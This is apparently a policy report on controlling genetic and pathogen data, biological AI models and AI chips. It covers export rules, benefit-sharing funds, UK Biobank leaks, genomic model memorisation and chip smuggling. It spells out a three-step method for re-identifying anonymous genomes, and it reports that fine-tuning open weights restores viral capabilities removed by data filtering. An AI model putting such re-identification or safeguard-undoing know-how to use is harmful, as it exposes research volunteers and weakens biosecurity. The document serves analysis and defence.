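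The Commerce Department has controlled instruments too. In January 2025 it began requiring licences to export certain advanced flow cytometers, which sort and measure cells, and mass spectrometers for studying proteins, because officials were concerned that these machines produce large amounts of high-quality data for training biological AI models. The rule does not cover ordinary DNA sequencers, and controlling those would achieve little against China because the Chinese company MGI makes its own. China has also restricted trade in instruments, barring the American company Illumina from selling sequencers there in March 2025.

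In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed restricting American investment in some foreign biotechnology, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). These measures may slow a rival's industry or keep its products out of American hospitals. They are a poor substitute for data controls when a university already holds the data, because anyone with access can send it abroad without buying equipment from BGI.

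### Do the benefits justify the cost to research?

Licata argues that genomic data could help a hostile state to build biological weapons and to identify intelligence officers and their families. Most experts consider weapons aimed at particular genes a distant prospect, but using the data to identify people is more plausible. In 2018 the geneticist Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated that searching a database of about 1.3 million people could find a third cousin or closer relative for about 60 per cent of Americans of European descent. An investigator can then often use family trees and public records to identify the person whose DNA was searched.

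A foreign intelligence service could identify few people from 150 genomes and would need a very large dataset to identify many. A low threshold makes it somewhat harder to build one from small purchases, but the rule counts each supplier separately, so a buyer could in principle get 100 genomes from each of many hospitals. Hackers can also steal data. In 2023, they obtained ancestry information and other profile details on 6.9 million customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe, mostly through a feature that let users find relatives.

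The best evidence that commercial data sales pose a threat concerns non-genetic data. Licata reports that researchers at Duke University bought records on nearly 30,000 American service members for between 12 and 32 cents each. The records included home addresses and health conditions, which are easier to use for blackmail than a genome.

The effect on research is also poorly measured. The Department of Justice estimated that record-keeping for restricted transactions would cost about 1,500 companies a total of some $24 million a year, but this leaves out studies that scientists abandon or never propose. The clearest figure comes from Europe and concerns research between allies, with no ban in place. Three associations of science academies reported in 2021 that GDPR had affected more than 5,000 joint projects with NIH, which could not sign the standard contracts because it could not submit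 to foreign courts.

The case for restrictions is strongest for large collections of unpublished genomes, especially when the recipient could link them to names. It is much weaker for cancer statistics, which contain no genomes and help scientists in China and the United States study the same diseases. A secure system like the one Europe is building could let foreign scientists analyse sensitive data without taking a copy. American rules leave little room for this because the Data Security Program counts even viewing the data as access.

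## Can genetic data be traced after it is shared?

National rules on exporting genetic data mostly bind the sender. Diplomats have argued longest about what happens afterwards to data from plants, animals and microbes, because many countries want a share of the money when a company uses a sequence from their territory.

Under the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 addition to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a company that wants to collect a plant in Kenya may have to negotiate with Kenya and promise it a share of the benefits. *How can biological databases support the new UN mechanism for benefit-sharing* (Raposo, Faggionato and colleagues, 2026) reports that many governments regarded open access to DNA sequences as a loophole. Governments could close it by tracing each sequence to its users and charging them, or by charging whole industries without tracing sequences.

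### A number for every sequence

Scientists can already trace genetic sequences through a system they built for research rather than regulation. Three public archives, in the United States, Britain and Japan, form the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC) and copy one another's new entries every 24 hours. Each entry gets an accession number, which most life-science journals require authors to report. *Combined Study on Digital Sequence Information in Public and Private Databases* (2020), commissioned by the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, examined 743 sequence databases. Of these, 705 took data from the INSDC or linked to it, and the rest used its accession numbers.

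A reader can follow a sequence from a scientific paper to its database entry and on to other databases, but tracing it back to a country is harder. Only 16 per cent of entries gave a country of origin, and about 6 per cent linked to a sample in a public collection. Some gaps are unavoidable, since a laboratory mouse, for example, has no meaningful country of origin. But in a check of entries that gave no country, 44 per cent had an accompanying paper that named one.

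Reporting of where sequences were collected has improved. In 2023 the INSDC began requiring the place and date of collection for new sequences from the environment. Raposo and colleagues found a location for 46 per cent of the sequences added in the past five years, but for only 17 per cent of all 307 million sequences.

*Digital Sequence Information and the Access and Benefit-Sharing Obligation* points out that people who deposit sequences can also give the wrong country, by mistake or on purpose. The CBD study found no false countries in the entries it checked by hand, but the depositors had little reason to lie. A system that charged for sequences from some countries and not others would give depositors a reason to lie.

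### Where the trail ends

An accession number is a label attached to the sequence, and anyone can remove it. The CBD study compares it to the barcode on a bag of crisps. Once a shoplifter throws away the bag, nobody can tell the crisps from any others.

A DNA sequence can sometimes serve as its own label if it is long enough. DNA has four letters, so there are about a billion possible 15-letter sequences. GenBank, the American archive, held 321 billion letters in 2019, so a random 15-letter sequence would appear in it about 300 times by chance. A random 30-letter sequence would have roughly a one in four million chance of appearing. These estimates treat DNA as random, but related species share long stretches of it, so even a much longer sequence may not point to one organism, let alone one country.

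Databases also merge sequences. Raposo and colleagues describe a chain that starts in the European archive, with raw sequences from soil, seawater and similar samples. A second database processes them, and a third groups similar proteins and keeps representatives of each group. An AI program then predicted the shapes of more than 600 million of these proteins, and scientists now search the predictions with another tool. A company that finds a useful enzyme at the end of this chain may have no single country to pay. The team checked 18 relevant databases, and only five had a visible field for where a sample came from.

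Patents also make sequences harder to trace. About 20 per cent of GenBank's entries come from patent applications. A sequence in an application often gets a new accession number even if it is already in the archive, and the country of origin does not carry over.

The archives could record who downloads what, but this would reveal little about later use. All the companies interviewed for the CBD study worked with their own copies of some or all of the INSDC's data. When a company searches its own copy, the archive has no record of which sequences it found useful. Internet addresses show roughly where a computer is, but privacy law prevented the European archive from giving the researchers even its user numbers by country.

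The study also considered a blockchain, a shared public record of every transaction. Bitcoin's blockchain works partly because a coin is worthless outside it, but a DNA sequence is just as useful after someone copies it out of the blockchain. Bitcoin handled at most seven transactions a second, while one European institute received more than 300 data requests a second.

These findings come largely from people with a stake in open databases. Amber Scholz, of a German microbe collection, was a lead author of the CBD study and an author of the 2026 paper, and many of the other authors work for databases or collections. Supporters of tracing accuse rich countries of exaggerating the difficulty. They have a point about the early stages, because the companies in the CBD study could trace sequences they had produced themselves to the original samples. A law could require companies to disclose these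 origins when they apply for a patent, but it would rely on them to be honest about everything they had downloaded.

### The Cali Fund

The convention's members chose to charge industries. In 2022 they agreed to set up a global fund and keep access to sequences open, which ruled out paywalls and subscriptions. In 2024, in Cali, Colombia, they settled how the fund would work. Companies in sectors that rely on sequence data, such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, should pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue each year if they exceed two of three limits: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profits. Universities and public databases are exempt.

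The CBD study had suggested a system of this kind. Officials don't need to know which sequence a company used or where it came from. But payment is voluntary. The Cali Fund's designers had mentioned the possibility of a billion dollars a year. By 20 October 2026 the fund had collected $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

The money came from two British companies, Prozomix ($5,000) and TierraViva AI ($1,000), and a Belgian company, E-BIOM ($1,085). A company just above the sales and profit limits would owe about $50,000 a year, seven times the total so far.

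Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told the news agency AFP that companies may ask why they should pay when their competitors do not. No country has a law that encourages payment. Companies also fear paying twice, because a national authority with its own rules may not accept the fund's certificate. The drug industry's international federation objects that the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use sequence data to discover medicines.

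This is a failure of enforcement, not tracing, because a tax office could calculate 0.1 per cent of a company's revenue without knowing anything about DNA. Tracing could become necessary again if companies win a narrower charge. At the October 2026 summit in Armenia, the president's draft decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the two rates but called for a study of payments based on particular products and services. Under such payments, a drug company would have to work out which of its products used sequence data, and an auditor would have to check the answer.

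### Viruses and the Pandemic Agreement

Governments are having a similar argument about viruses that could cause a pandemic. In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. But they postponed the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished.

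The annex is meant to have countries quickly share samples and sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for vaccines, treatments and money. The IGWG Bureau leads the working group that is negotiating it. In a March 2026 version, the bureau's *Draft PABS Annex text* (2026), manufacturers that sign a contract with WHO would offer it 20 per cent of their output of the relevant products during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

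Under the draft, every sample and sequence would carry a permanent identifier, much like an accession number. The rules would be stricter for physical samples than for sequences. A laboratory in WHO's network would have to tell WHO whenever it passed on a sample. A database would have to record the country and laboratory that a sequence came from, tell users about their obligations and warn them that they could lose access. But it would not have to register its users, so it could hardly tell whose access to remove.

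Several governments want to know who uses shared genetic data. Malaysia's proposal, published by WHO, would open a WHO database to all registered users who accept an access agreement. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, criticised an earlier European plan for not requiring traceability when people obtain sequences. In *SC comments on EU Proposal on PABS of 17 October 2025* (2025), it argued that without binding terms on every transfer, nobody could follow how people used or sold the material.

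*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival models that had been proposed by July 2026. Under the African countries' model, governments would keep control of samples and raw data, which users would access through a network of national and regional institutions. The EU's model would connect existing databases under shared rules, with different kinds of access. The two sides disagree on whether users must register and whether they may download raw data. The EU and other industrialised countries fear that strict contracts from the first stage of research would slow science and encourage people to avoid the system.

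Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) seem to agree on permanent identifiers, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. After the September round, they still disagreed on whether sharing would be a legal duty. In November, the Brazilian ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (quoted in News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The annex was still unfinished, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target.

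Even a finished PABS annex might not make genetic sequences traceable. A WHO system that records the movements of physical flu samples is a partial precedent, but there is no established way to follow sequences after they enter an open database. *Africa's Critical Role in Shaping and Implementing the Pandemic Agreement's PABS Annex* acknowledges this gap while arguing for traceability. Laboratories in many countries may also sequence nearly identical viruses during an outbreak, so a vaccine maker could truthfully say that it had used another laboratory's sequence.

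It would be more practical to impose the obligation when a company seeks approval for a vaccine or sells it, as *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) proposes. A regulator has to approve the vaccine anyway, and could require the company to set aside doses without needing proof of which sequence it used. This would work best in countries with large markets, but their governments often want to protect the companies they would have to impose the condition on. It would also do nothing about someone who downloads a sequence to build a weapon, because that person will never apply for approval.

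### What GISAID gains by knowing its users

GISAID, a database of virus sequences, has long required users to identify themselves. It opened in 2008, soon after Indonesia stopped sending bird-flu samples to WHO laboratories, objecting that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines its people might not be able to afford. As a compromise with reluctant countries, GISAID gives free access to users who register and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them and not pass the sequences to anyone outside the system.

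The compromise persuaded many laboratories to share their data. By 2023 they had deposited more than 15 million genomes of the Covid-19 virus, including many from countries that might not have used an open archive.

In 2021, hundreds of scientists signed an open letter calling for Covid-19 sequences to go into open databases, partly because GISAID bans users from passing on its data, which makes it hard to publish the full data behind a study. Others say that GISAID has cut off users without a clear explanation and that its management is secretive.

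A dispute in March 2023 showed the power and limits of GISAID's access rules. Chinese scientists had uploaded sequences from the Wuhan market linked to early Covid-19 cases, and an international group found and downloaded them. The sequences soon disappeared from view. The group published an analysis showing that some samples contained DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. GISAID knew who had the data, accused the group of breaking its rules and temporarily suspended its members' access, but the group still had its copies.

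### A genome without a name

Human genetic data usually goes to researchers without names, but the DNA can still reveal whose it is. In 2013 Melissa Gymrek, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues demonstrated this with anonymous genomes that anyone could download. Their method relied on the fact that fathers usually pass both their surname and their Y chromosome to their sons:

1. The researchers read a set of markers on a man's Y chromosome from his published genome.
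2. They searched for the markers on public family-history websites, where men post their own results under their surnames. A close match suggested the man's surname.
3. They combined the surname with the man's age and home state, which were also public, and searched ordinary records for someone who fitted.

The researchers identified nearly 50 people, including relatives of the men they had started with. They estimated that their method would find the right surname for about 12 per cent of white American men. The repository then stopped publishing participants' ages, but this could not affect copies people had already made.

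People's genomes are distinctive enough for the owner of a dataset to recognise a leaked copy. If two letters are equally common at some position in the genome, two unrelated people will have the same pair of letters there 37.5 per cent of the time. They will match at all of 30 such positions, if the positions are independent, only about once in 6 trillion comparisons. An investigator with the original dataset can therefore check a suspicious file against it in moments.

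Unlike a hash, this test still works if someone converts the file to another format or deletes half the participants. A thief could disguise the genomes only by changing so many letters that the data would lose much of its scientific value. Disguising a stolen AI model is easier, because a thief can change its weights a good deal without making it less useful.

But a copy has to be found before it can be recognised, and a foreign agency would be unlikely to post stolen genomes online. As with AI models, a match does not necessarily show who leaked the file, and it does not recover the copy.

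### The leaks from UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a British charity that holds health records, body scans and DNA data from half a million volunteers, who joined between 2006 and 2010. Approved researchers around the world use them to study disease. For years researchers downloaded the data under a contract that forbade them to share it or try to identify anyone. In 2021 the charity opened an online platform for analysing the data, and it later made the platform the normal way to access them. The charity has offered the volunteers' whole genomes only on the platform.

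In March 2026 the Guardian reported that researchers had repeatedly exposed UK Biobank data online, apparently by accident. Scientists often publish the code behind a study so that others can check it, and some had posted participants' data along with the code. One file contained hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. UK Biobank replied that the data did not include names or addresses and that it had seen no evidence that anyone had been identified against their wishes. It had been asking the code-sharing site GitHub to take such files down.

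A more serious case followed in April, when the British government told Parliament that sellers had offered UK Biobank data on Alibaba's shopping websites. At least one of three listings appeared to cover all half a million volunteers. Alibaba removed the listings with the Chinese government's help, and officials did not believe anyone had bought the data. The charity again stressed that the data contained no names or contact details. It suspended three research institutions it identified as the source and temporarily closed the platform to limit what researchers could take out of it.

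Contracts had not stopped approved researchers from letting the data out, but UK Biobank could use them to work out where to look. It also gives each research project its own set of participant codes, which can identify the project a leaked file came from. This is a simple way to mark each recipient's copy, and it costs almost nothing.

The response depended on the sellers using a large public website whose owner was willing to help. Nobody knows how many copies were sold or shared privately. The lack of names also gives volunteers limited protection, since someone who knows a volunteer's birth month and the date of an operation may be able to identify their record without any DNA.

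### Open, registered or secure?

The owner of a genetic dataset can publish it, let registered users download it, or let them analyse it on the owner's computers without taking a copy.

| Design | Cost | What the owner knows | How data escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open database | Low for each user | Roughly where downloads go | Copying is allowed |
| Registered download | Somewhat higher, for checking users and settling disputes | Who took which data, and when | A user passes on a copy or loses it |
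| Secure environment | Highest for the owner, who provides computers, software and staff | Who ran which analysis | In the results users take out, or through weak checks on them |

The INSDC's three open archives cost $50 million to $60 million a year and serve 10 to 15 million people, or roughly $3 to $6 per person. The CBD study estimated that a closed platform for non-human sequences would cost far more. It would need nearly every tool a biologist might want, because scientists have to compare and modify sequences, not just view them. Sequences kept on such a platform would also lose value, since much of what scientists learn from a sequence comes from comparing it with all the others.

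Human genomes suit a secure environment much better. They are similar in length, researchers analyse them with fairly standard methods, and large collections are hard to download. Half a million genomes, at 50 gigabytes each after compression, would take up 25 petabytes and need more than seven months to transfer over a 10-gigabit connection. Researchers who share one copy on a platform also save money on storage, which offsets part of the owner's cost.

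Researchers need to take results out of a secure environment, and those results can reveal who is in the data. In 2008 the geneticist Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone who has a person's DNA can sometimes tell from a study's published averages whether that person took part. NIH then removed such averages from its public website. In some secure environments, staff check every file before a researcher may remove it. A limit on file size is cheaper and would stop anyone from taking thousands of genomes at once, but it could miss a list of diagnoses for half a million people, which can be smaller than a single genome.

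The best way to control access to pathogen data depends on how urgently people need the data. Laboratories tracking a new outbreak cannot wait weeks for permission, so open or registered access suits them better. The few datasets that show how to make a virus more dangerous have far fewer legitimate users, so their owners can check each user and keep the data on a secure system.

Moving genetic data into a secure environment does not protect copies that researchers already hold. UK Biobank's contracts require researchers to delete their copies when a project ends, but the charity cannot verify that they have done so.

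## What changes when AI models are trained on genetic data?

A researcher who deletes a genetic dataset when a project ends may keep an AI model trained on it. The model is a file of weights rather than a list of people's sequences, but the weights depend on the data. Anyone who sends the model abroad therefore also sends information learned from the data, and sometimes pieces of the data itself.

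Suppose a hospital in Boston trains a model on 5,000 patients' genomes to predict which mutations cause disease. American law bars the hospital from selling the genomes to a laboratory in Shanghai, but the laboratory might get much of what it wants by licensing the model.

### Models that learn from sequences

Biological AI models learn from data such as DNA sequences, protein structures and images rather than ordinary text, according to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*. One type, the genomic language model, learns to predict the next letter of DNA, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word of a text. It picks up patterns that scientists can use to judge whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, or to design a protein that does not exist in nature.

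The same abilities might someday help someone design a dangerous virus, but the first AI-designed viruses infect only bacteria, as the law professor Doni Bloomfield points out in Fordham University's *Could AI be used to make bioweapons*.

A model is usually much smaller than its training data. Evo 2, an open-weight genomic model, was trained on a collection of more than 8.8 trillion letters of DNA. At two bits per letter, the collection is 2.2 terabytes and takes about five hours to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. The version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights is 14 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight, and takes about two minutes to send. It could store less than 1 per cent of the letters even if it stored nothing else, so most of what it contains must be general patterns.

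### When does a model count as data?

The Department of Justice addresses AI models in two worked examples in its data security rule. In the first, the American subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. If the chatbot can reproduce the records when prompted, and the subsidiary knows or should know this, the sale to the parent is prohibited, even if the contract has no terms about data and the parent never receives the weights.

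In the second example, an online gambling company has an algorithm that identifies impulsive users and may reveal the personal details it was trained on. Another firm licenses the algorithm and passes it to its parent in a country of concern, so that the parent can extract those details. The department treats this as an illegal evasion of the rule.

Neither example involves genomes, but the same prohibition covers genomic data at a much lower threshold. For the Boston hospital, the answer would depend on whether its model can reveal patients' DNA. The Department of Justice accepts that licensing a chatbot does not necessarily give access to its training data. So a model trained on the genomes could apparently go to Shanghai if it could not reproduce them. This is odd, because the department's programme page lists AI development among the hostile uses of such data.

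The rule does not specify how the hospital should test its model, or how often a model must reproduce records before the hospital should know that it does. The rule also covers only commercial dealings, so a hospital that put the model online for free would probably fall outside it, unless it did so to evade the rule. China's draft export catalogue is broader because it restricts models trained on "important data" whether or not they can reproduce any of that data.

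### How much do models remember?

*Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Evo 2 could be made to reproduce its training data. The researchers prompted the model with 300 or 500 letters from a known sequence and had it generate the next 5,000, up to 30 times per prompt. They treated at least eight nearly identical continuations as a sign that the model might be reproducing memorized data rather than generating a new sequence.

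About 91,000 prompts produced 888 such groups. In 85 of them, a stretch of at least 500 letters matched the training data almost exactly, and the longest match was the full 5,000 letters. But related organisms share a lot of DNA, so a match doesn't prove that the model memorised a particular record. Only 22 groups passed stricter checks, which included a requirement to match just one of the records searched. When Mao and colleagues also excluded matches that close relatives in their own source collection could explain, 11 remained, or 4 under a tougher standard.

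Evo 2 can reproduce long training sequences, but it rarely does. The sequences were public and came mostly from bacterial viruses and plasmids (small pieces of DNA that bacteria carry), so the experiment does not show that anyone could recover a person's genome.

The Boston hospital's model may be more at risk, because developers often adapt an existing model by training it further on a small collection. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) planted random sequences in sets of 1,000 training sequences and checked whether four models could complete them. Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, completed every planted sequence in the three sets of real DNA, even those it had seen only once. DNABERT-2 completed 12 to 15 per cent. A small model built for the study completed about 10 per cent of the sequences planted once and nearly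 all of those planted 20 times.

These tests did not use patients' genomes, and real DNA may be easier or harder to memorise than random letters. But the results give a hospital good reason to test a model before licensing it. The hospital could also remove duplicate records, which sharply reduces memorisation in ordinary language models, although Nemecek and colleagues found no test of this on genomic ones. A stronger method, differential privacy, mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any single record can influence the model, but it makes the model less accurate.

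Memorisation could also help the owner of a stolen dataset. In the same study, all four models responded slightly differently to sequences from their training data than to new ones. The difference was too small to be reliable for a single sequence, but an owner could compare a suspect model's responses to hundreds of stolen records with its responses to similar records it was not trained on. The owner could also plant a few invented sequences in the data beforehand, then check whether the model completes them. These tests could link a dataset to a model, but they require access to the model, which a foreign agency would be unlikely to grant.

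### Leaving viruses out of training

Some developers have tried to limit misuse by withholding data from their models. Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. The training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins. Both models then did worse on tests involving such viruses.

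Leaving data out of training is a weak safeguard if others can download the model's weights and train it on the missing data. Some members of Bloomfield's team did this with Evo 2, and its predictions about human viruses improved. They could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned, because nobody had a version of Evo 2 trained on all the data for comparison.

A team from the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere trained matching protein models with and without viral data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models trained without viral data did worse on viral proteins and about as well on others. The gap on viral proteins was wider in larger models. But further training on the withheld data restored nearly all the lost performance at little cost, even in the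 largest model.

The study also gives some support for controls on data. When the team withheld data on only certain groups of viruses, the models mostly got worse at those groups alone, so they seem to need data on the particular viruses, not just on viruses in general. But the team tested only one family of models, and it measured predictions about proteins rather than anyone's ability to cause harm.

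### Grading pathogen data by risk

If withholding data from a model works only while others cannot get the data, governments could restrict the data itself. Bloomfield and colleagues developed their five Biosecurity Data Levels for this purpose, with stricter controls at each successive level. They first presented the scheme at a 2025 workshop and published a shorter version, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), in *Science*.

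| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Most biological data | Open to all |
| 1 | Plain sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How certain animal viruses behave | Users prove who they are |
| 3 | How certain human viruses behave | The owner approves each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Variants more dangerous than the known forms | Users also pass a screening in advance |

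The restrictions would apply only to new data. In the American version, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, using a simple tool from the board. A local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

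The rules would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants, unlike much of American biosafety policy. If Congress were slow to act, NIH could begin with its own grantees.

Euronews (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling for stronger safeguards on a small subset of new data. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the researchers endorsed the principle of data controls at a conference, which does not mean they agreed on these five levels.

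Other proposals would control the models. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends sorting tools by risk and checking who uses the riskier ones. This approach suits tools that developers host themselves, but they release most specialised biological models as open weights.

### Objections from open science

Scientists share pathogen data because it helps them detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites WHO on these benefits, along with experts who fear that restrictions would slow research and international cooperation. Some also doubt that withholding pathogen data would limit AI capabilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. The results from Maiwald and colleagues count against this last objection, at least for the kind of model they tested.

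*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) is generally sympathetic to the scheme but argues that its exception for outbreaks would be hardest to apply in the first weeks. Scientists published the genome of the new virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were choosing their designs before WHO declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the virus was.

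The plain genome would have been at level 1, so vaccine makers could probably have obtained it quickly by registering. Studies of how the virus entered cells and evaded antibodies would have been at level 3 or 4, where delays could have mattered more. An automatic trigger, such as a set number of human cases, would avoid waiting for a panel.

Slow approvals are also a problem outside emergencies. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary, which is why they propose the deadlines and appeals. It is hard to predict whether a new board would meet its deadlines, and secure computers powerful enough to train AI models would be expensive.

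Supporters also argue that controls can make more data and models available. EBRC (2026), an American engineering biology consortium, wants to connect the government's biological datasets but warns that combining individually harmless records may reveal a person's identity or a pathogen's traits. It considers managed access the way to open such a collection safely. Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers could publish model weights with less worry if the data needed to make the models dangerous was hard to get.

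### Export controls and safety tests

Controls on biological information can also hinder people trying to prevent its misuse. Before releasing a chatbot, leading developers ask experts, many of them foreign, to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) point out in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that showing a test question or a model's answer to a Canadian colleague in San Francisco may be a deemed export.

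A licence can take a month or more, but developers want to finish testing within weeks. A company might therefore use only American testers, test less or risk breaking the law. American testers face some uncertainty too, because the rules forbid them to assist in developing biological weapons anywhere in the world. The three lawyers think testing a model should not count as assistance, but the Commerce Department had not said so explicitly.

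The problem is smaller under the Commerce Department's rules than under the State Department's. The Commerce Department doesn't require companies to get a licence to share certain biological technology with nationals of countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against chemical and biological weapons and include most American allies. The State Department's rules cover agents modified for military use and require permission for almost every foreigner. Both departments can issue permits that last several years, so a company that plans ahead doesn't have to apply for every test.

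OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were an obstacle to safety testing. This supports the argument, though a count of delayed or abandoned tests would be stronger evidence. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel also give the best counterargument, which is that the same rules give companies a reason to test thoroughly because a developer may be liable for what its model tells foreign users.

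They propose clear guidance and a narrow exemption for approved organisations, which would have to screen their testers, keep records and accept audits. The June 2026 order went further than the rules they criticise, because for two weeks it kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, even to look for dangers.

### Is new data easier to hold?

The viral sequences left out of Evo 2's training data are already in public archives, so controls would come too late for them. A new dataset that has never left the laboratory is much easier to control, because its owner knows where every copy is and can keep it in a secure environment from the start. Measuring how a virus behaves also takes more money and skill than downloading its sequence, so fewer laboratories can do it.

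The data's owner has to act before the study is published, because a journal may expect the data to be public by then. A small dataset is also easy to steal, since it may fit in an email. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest planting fake records that no legitimate project would need, so that anyone who opens one sets off an alarm.

Secrecy in one country achieves little if a laboratory elsewhere repeats the experiment and publishes the results. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their scheme can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Better models could also weaken the scheme if they learn enough from public sequences alone.

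A secure environment must also control the models that scientists train inside it. If a scientist could take out the weights of a model trained on level 4 data, the model might pose much of the same danger as the data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar the export of weights trained on the most hazardous data, so outside scientists would have hosted access at most.

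## Are AI chips easier to track than AI models?

Large AI models run on specialised chips, which officials can count, inspect and seize. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China since 2022. The record since then suggests that chips are much easier to track than model weights, although smugglers have moved large numbers of chips. But even if officials knew where every chip was, they would not know which models the chips were running.

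### Why start with the hardware?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need data centers that use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Suppliers can refuse to sell the chips. And regulators can measure computation in operations, which gives them a rough guide to what a model can do.

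Chips are also much harder to multiply than files, because a smuggler has to obtain every chip rather than copy one. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make advanced chips, and three companies dominated the most advanced production: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use.

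Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, which leaves invoices, shipping records and electricity bills.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they had to extrapolate from reported cases and other signs of a black market.

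Members of a Texas smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of chips allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, according to Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million would be about 5,000 chips, a small fraction of the middle estimate for smuggling in 2024.

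In March 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against three people over a much larger scheme (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The three allegedly conspired to sell billions of dollars' worth of American-assembled servers to buyers in China, and an FBI official said they had diverted hundreds of servers. Prosecutors say the three used false documents and roundabout shipping routes, and set out dummy servers to mislead inspectors. If so, the inspectors were counting servers without testing what was inside them. Police arrested two of the three, and the third was still at large at the time of the announcement.

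Ansari cites an assessment that the chip controls have been mostly successful, with relatively little diversion. That is hard to reconcile with the higher estimates of smuggling, but smuggled chips may be a modest share of what Chinese developers would have bought without the controls. Smuggled chips also cost more than chips bought through ordinary channels, and it is harder to get repairs and support for them.

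Tracking can only enforce the limits a government sets, and China can also buy some powerful chips legally. The Associated Press reports that the Commerce Department has approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced American chips, including Nvidia's H200, to Chinese buyers. That is more than six times the middle estimate for smuggling in 2024, though the approved chips have not necessarily been delivered.

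### Megaspeed and the scandal at Nvidia

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. American officials began looking into it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list the next month. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and questioned its chief executive, Alice Huang, but Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her.

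Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told reporters that the chips had never entered Singapore because Megaspeed had sent them to other countries. An inspection in Singapore therefore could not have established where they were. Singapore is still investigating whether the company made false declarations and whether servers shipped to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer* (Tatlow, 2026).

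Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted at a Senate hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

On 15 November, while Huang was out of office, the Commerce Department released a new rule on chips in foreign data centres. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal. The timing is consistent with this, but officials had probably been working on such a detailed rule for some time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security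 Council directed and wrote the rule.

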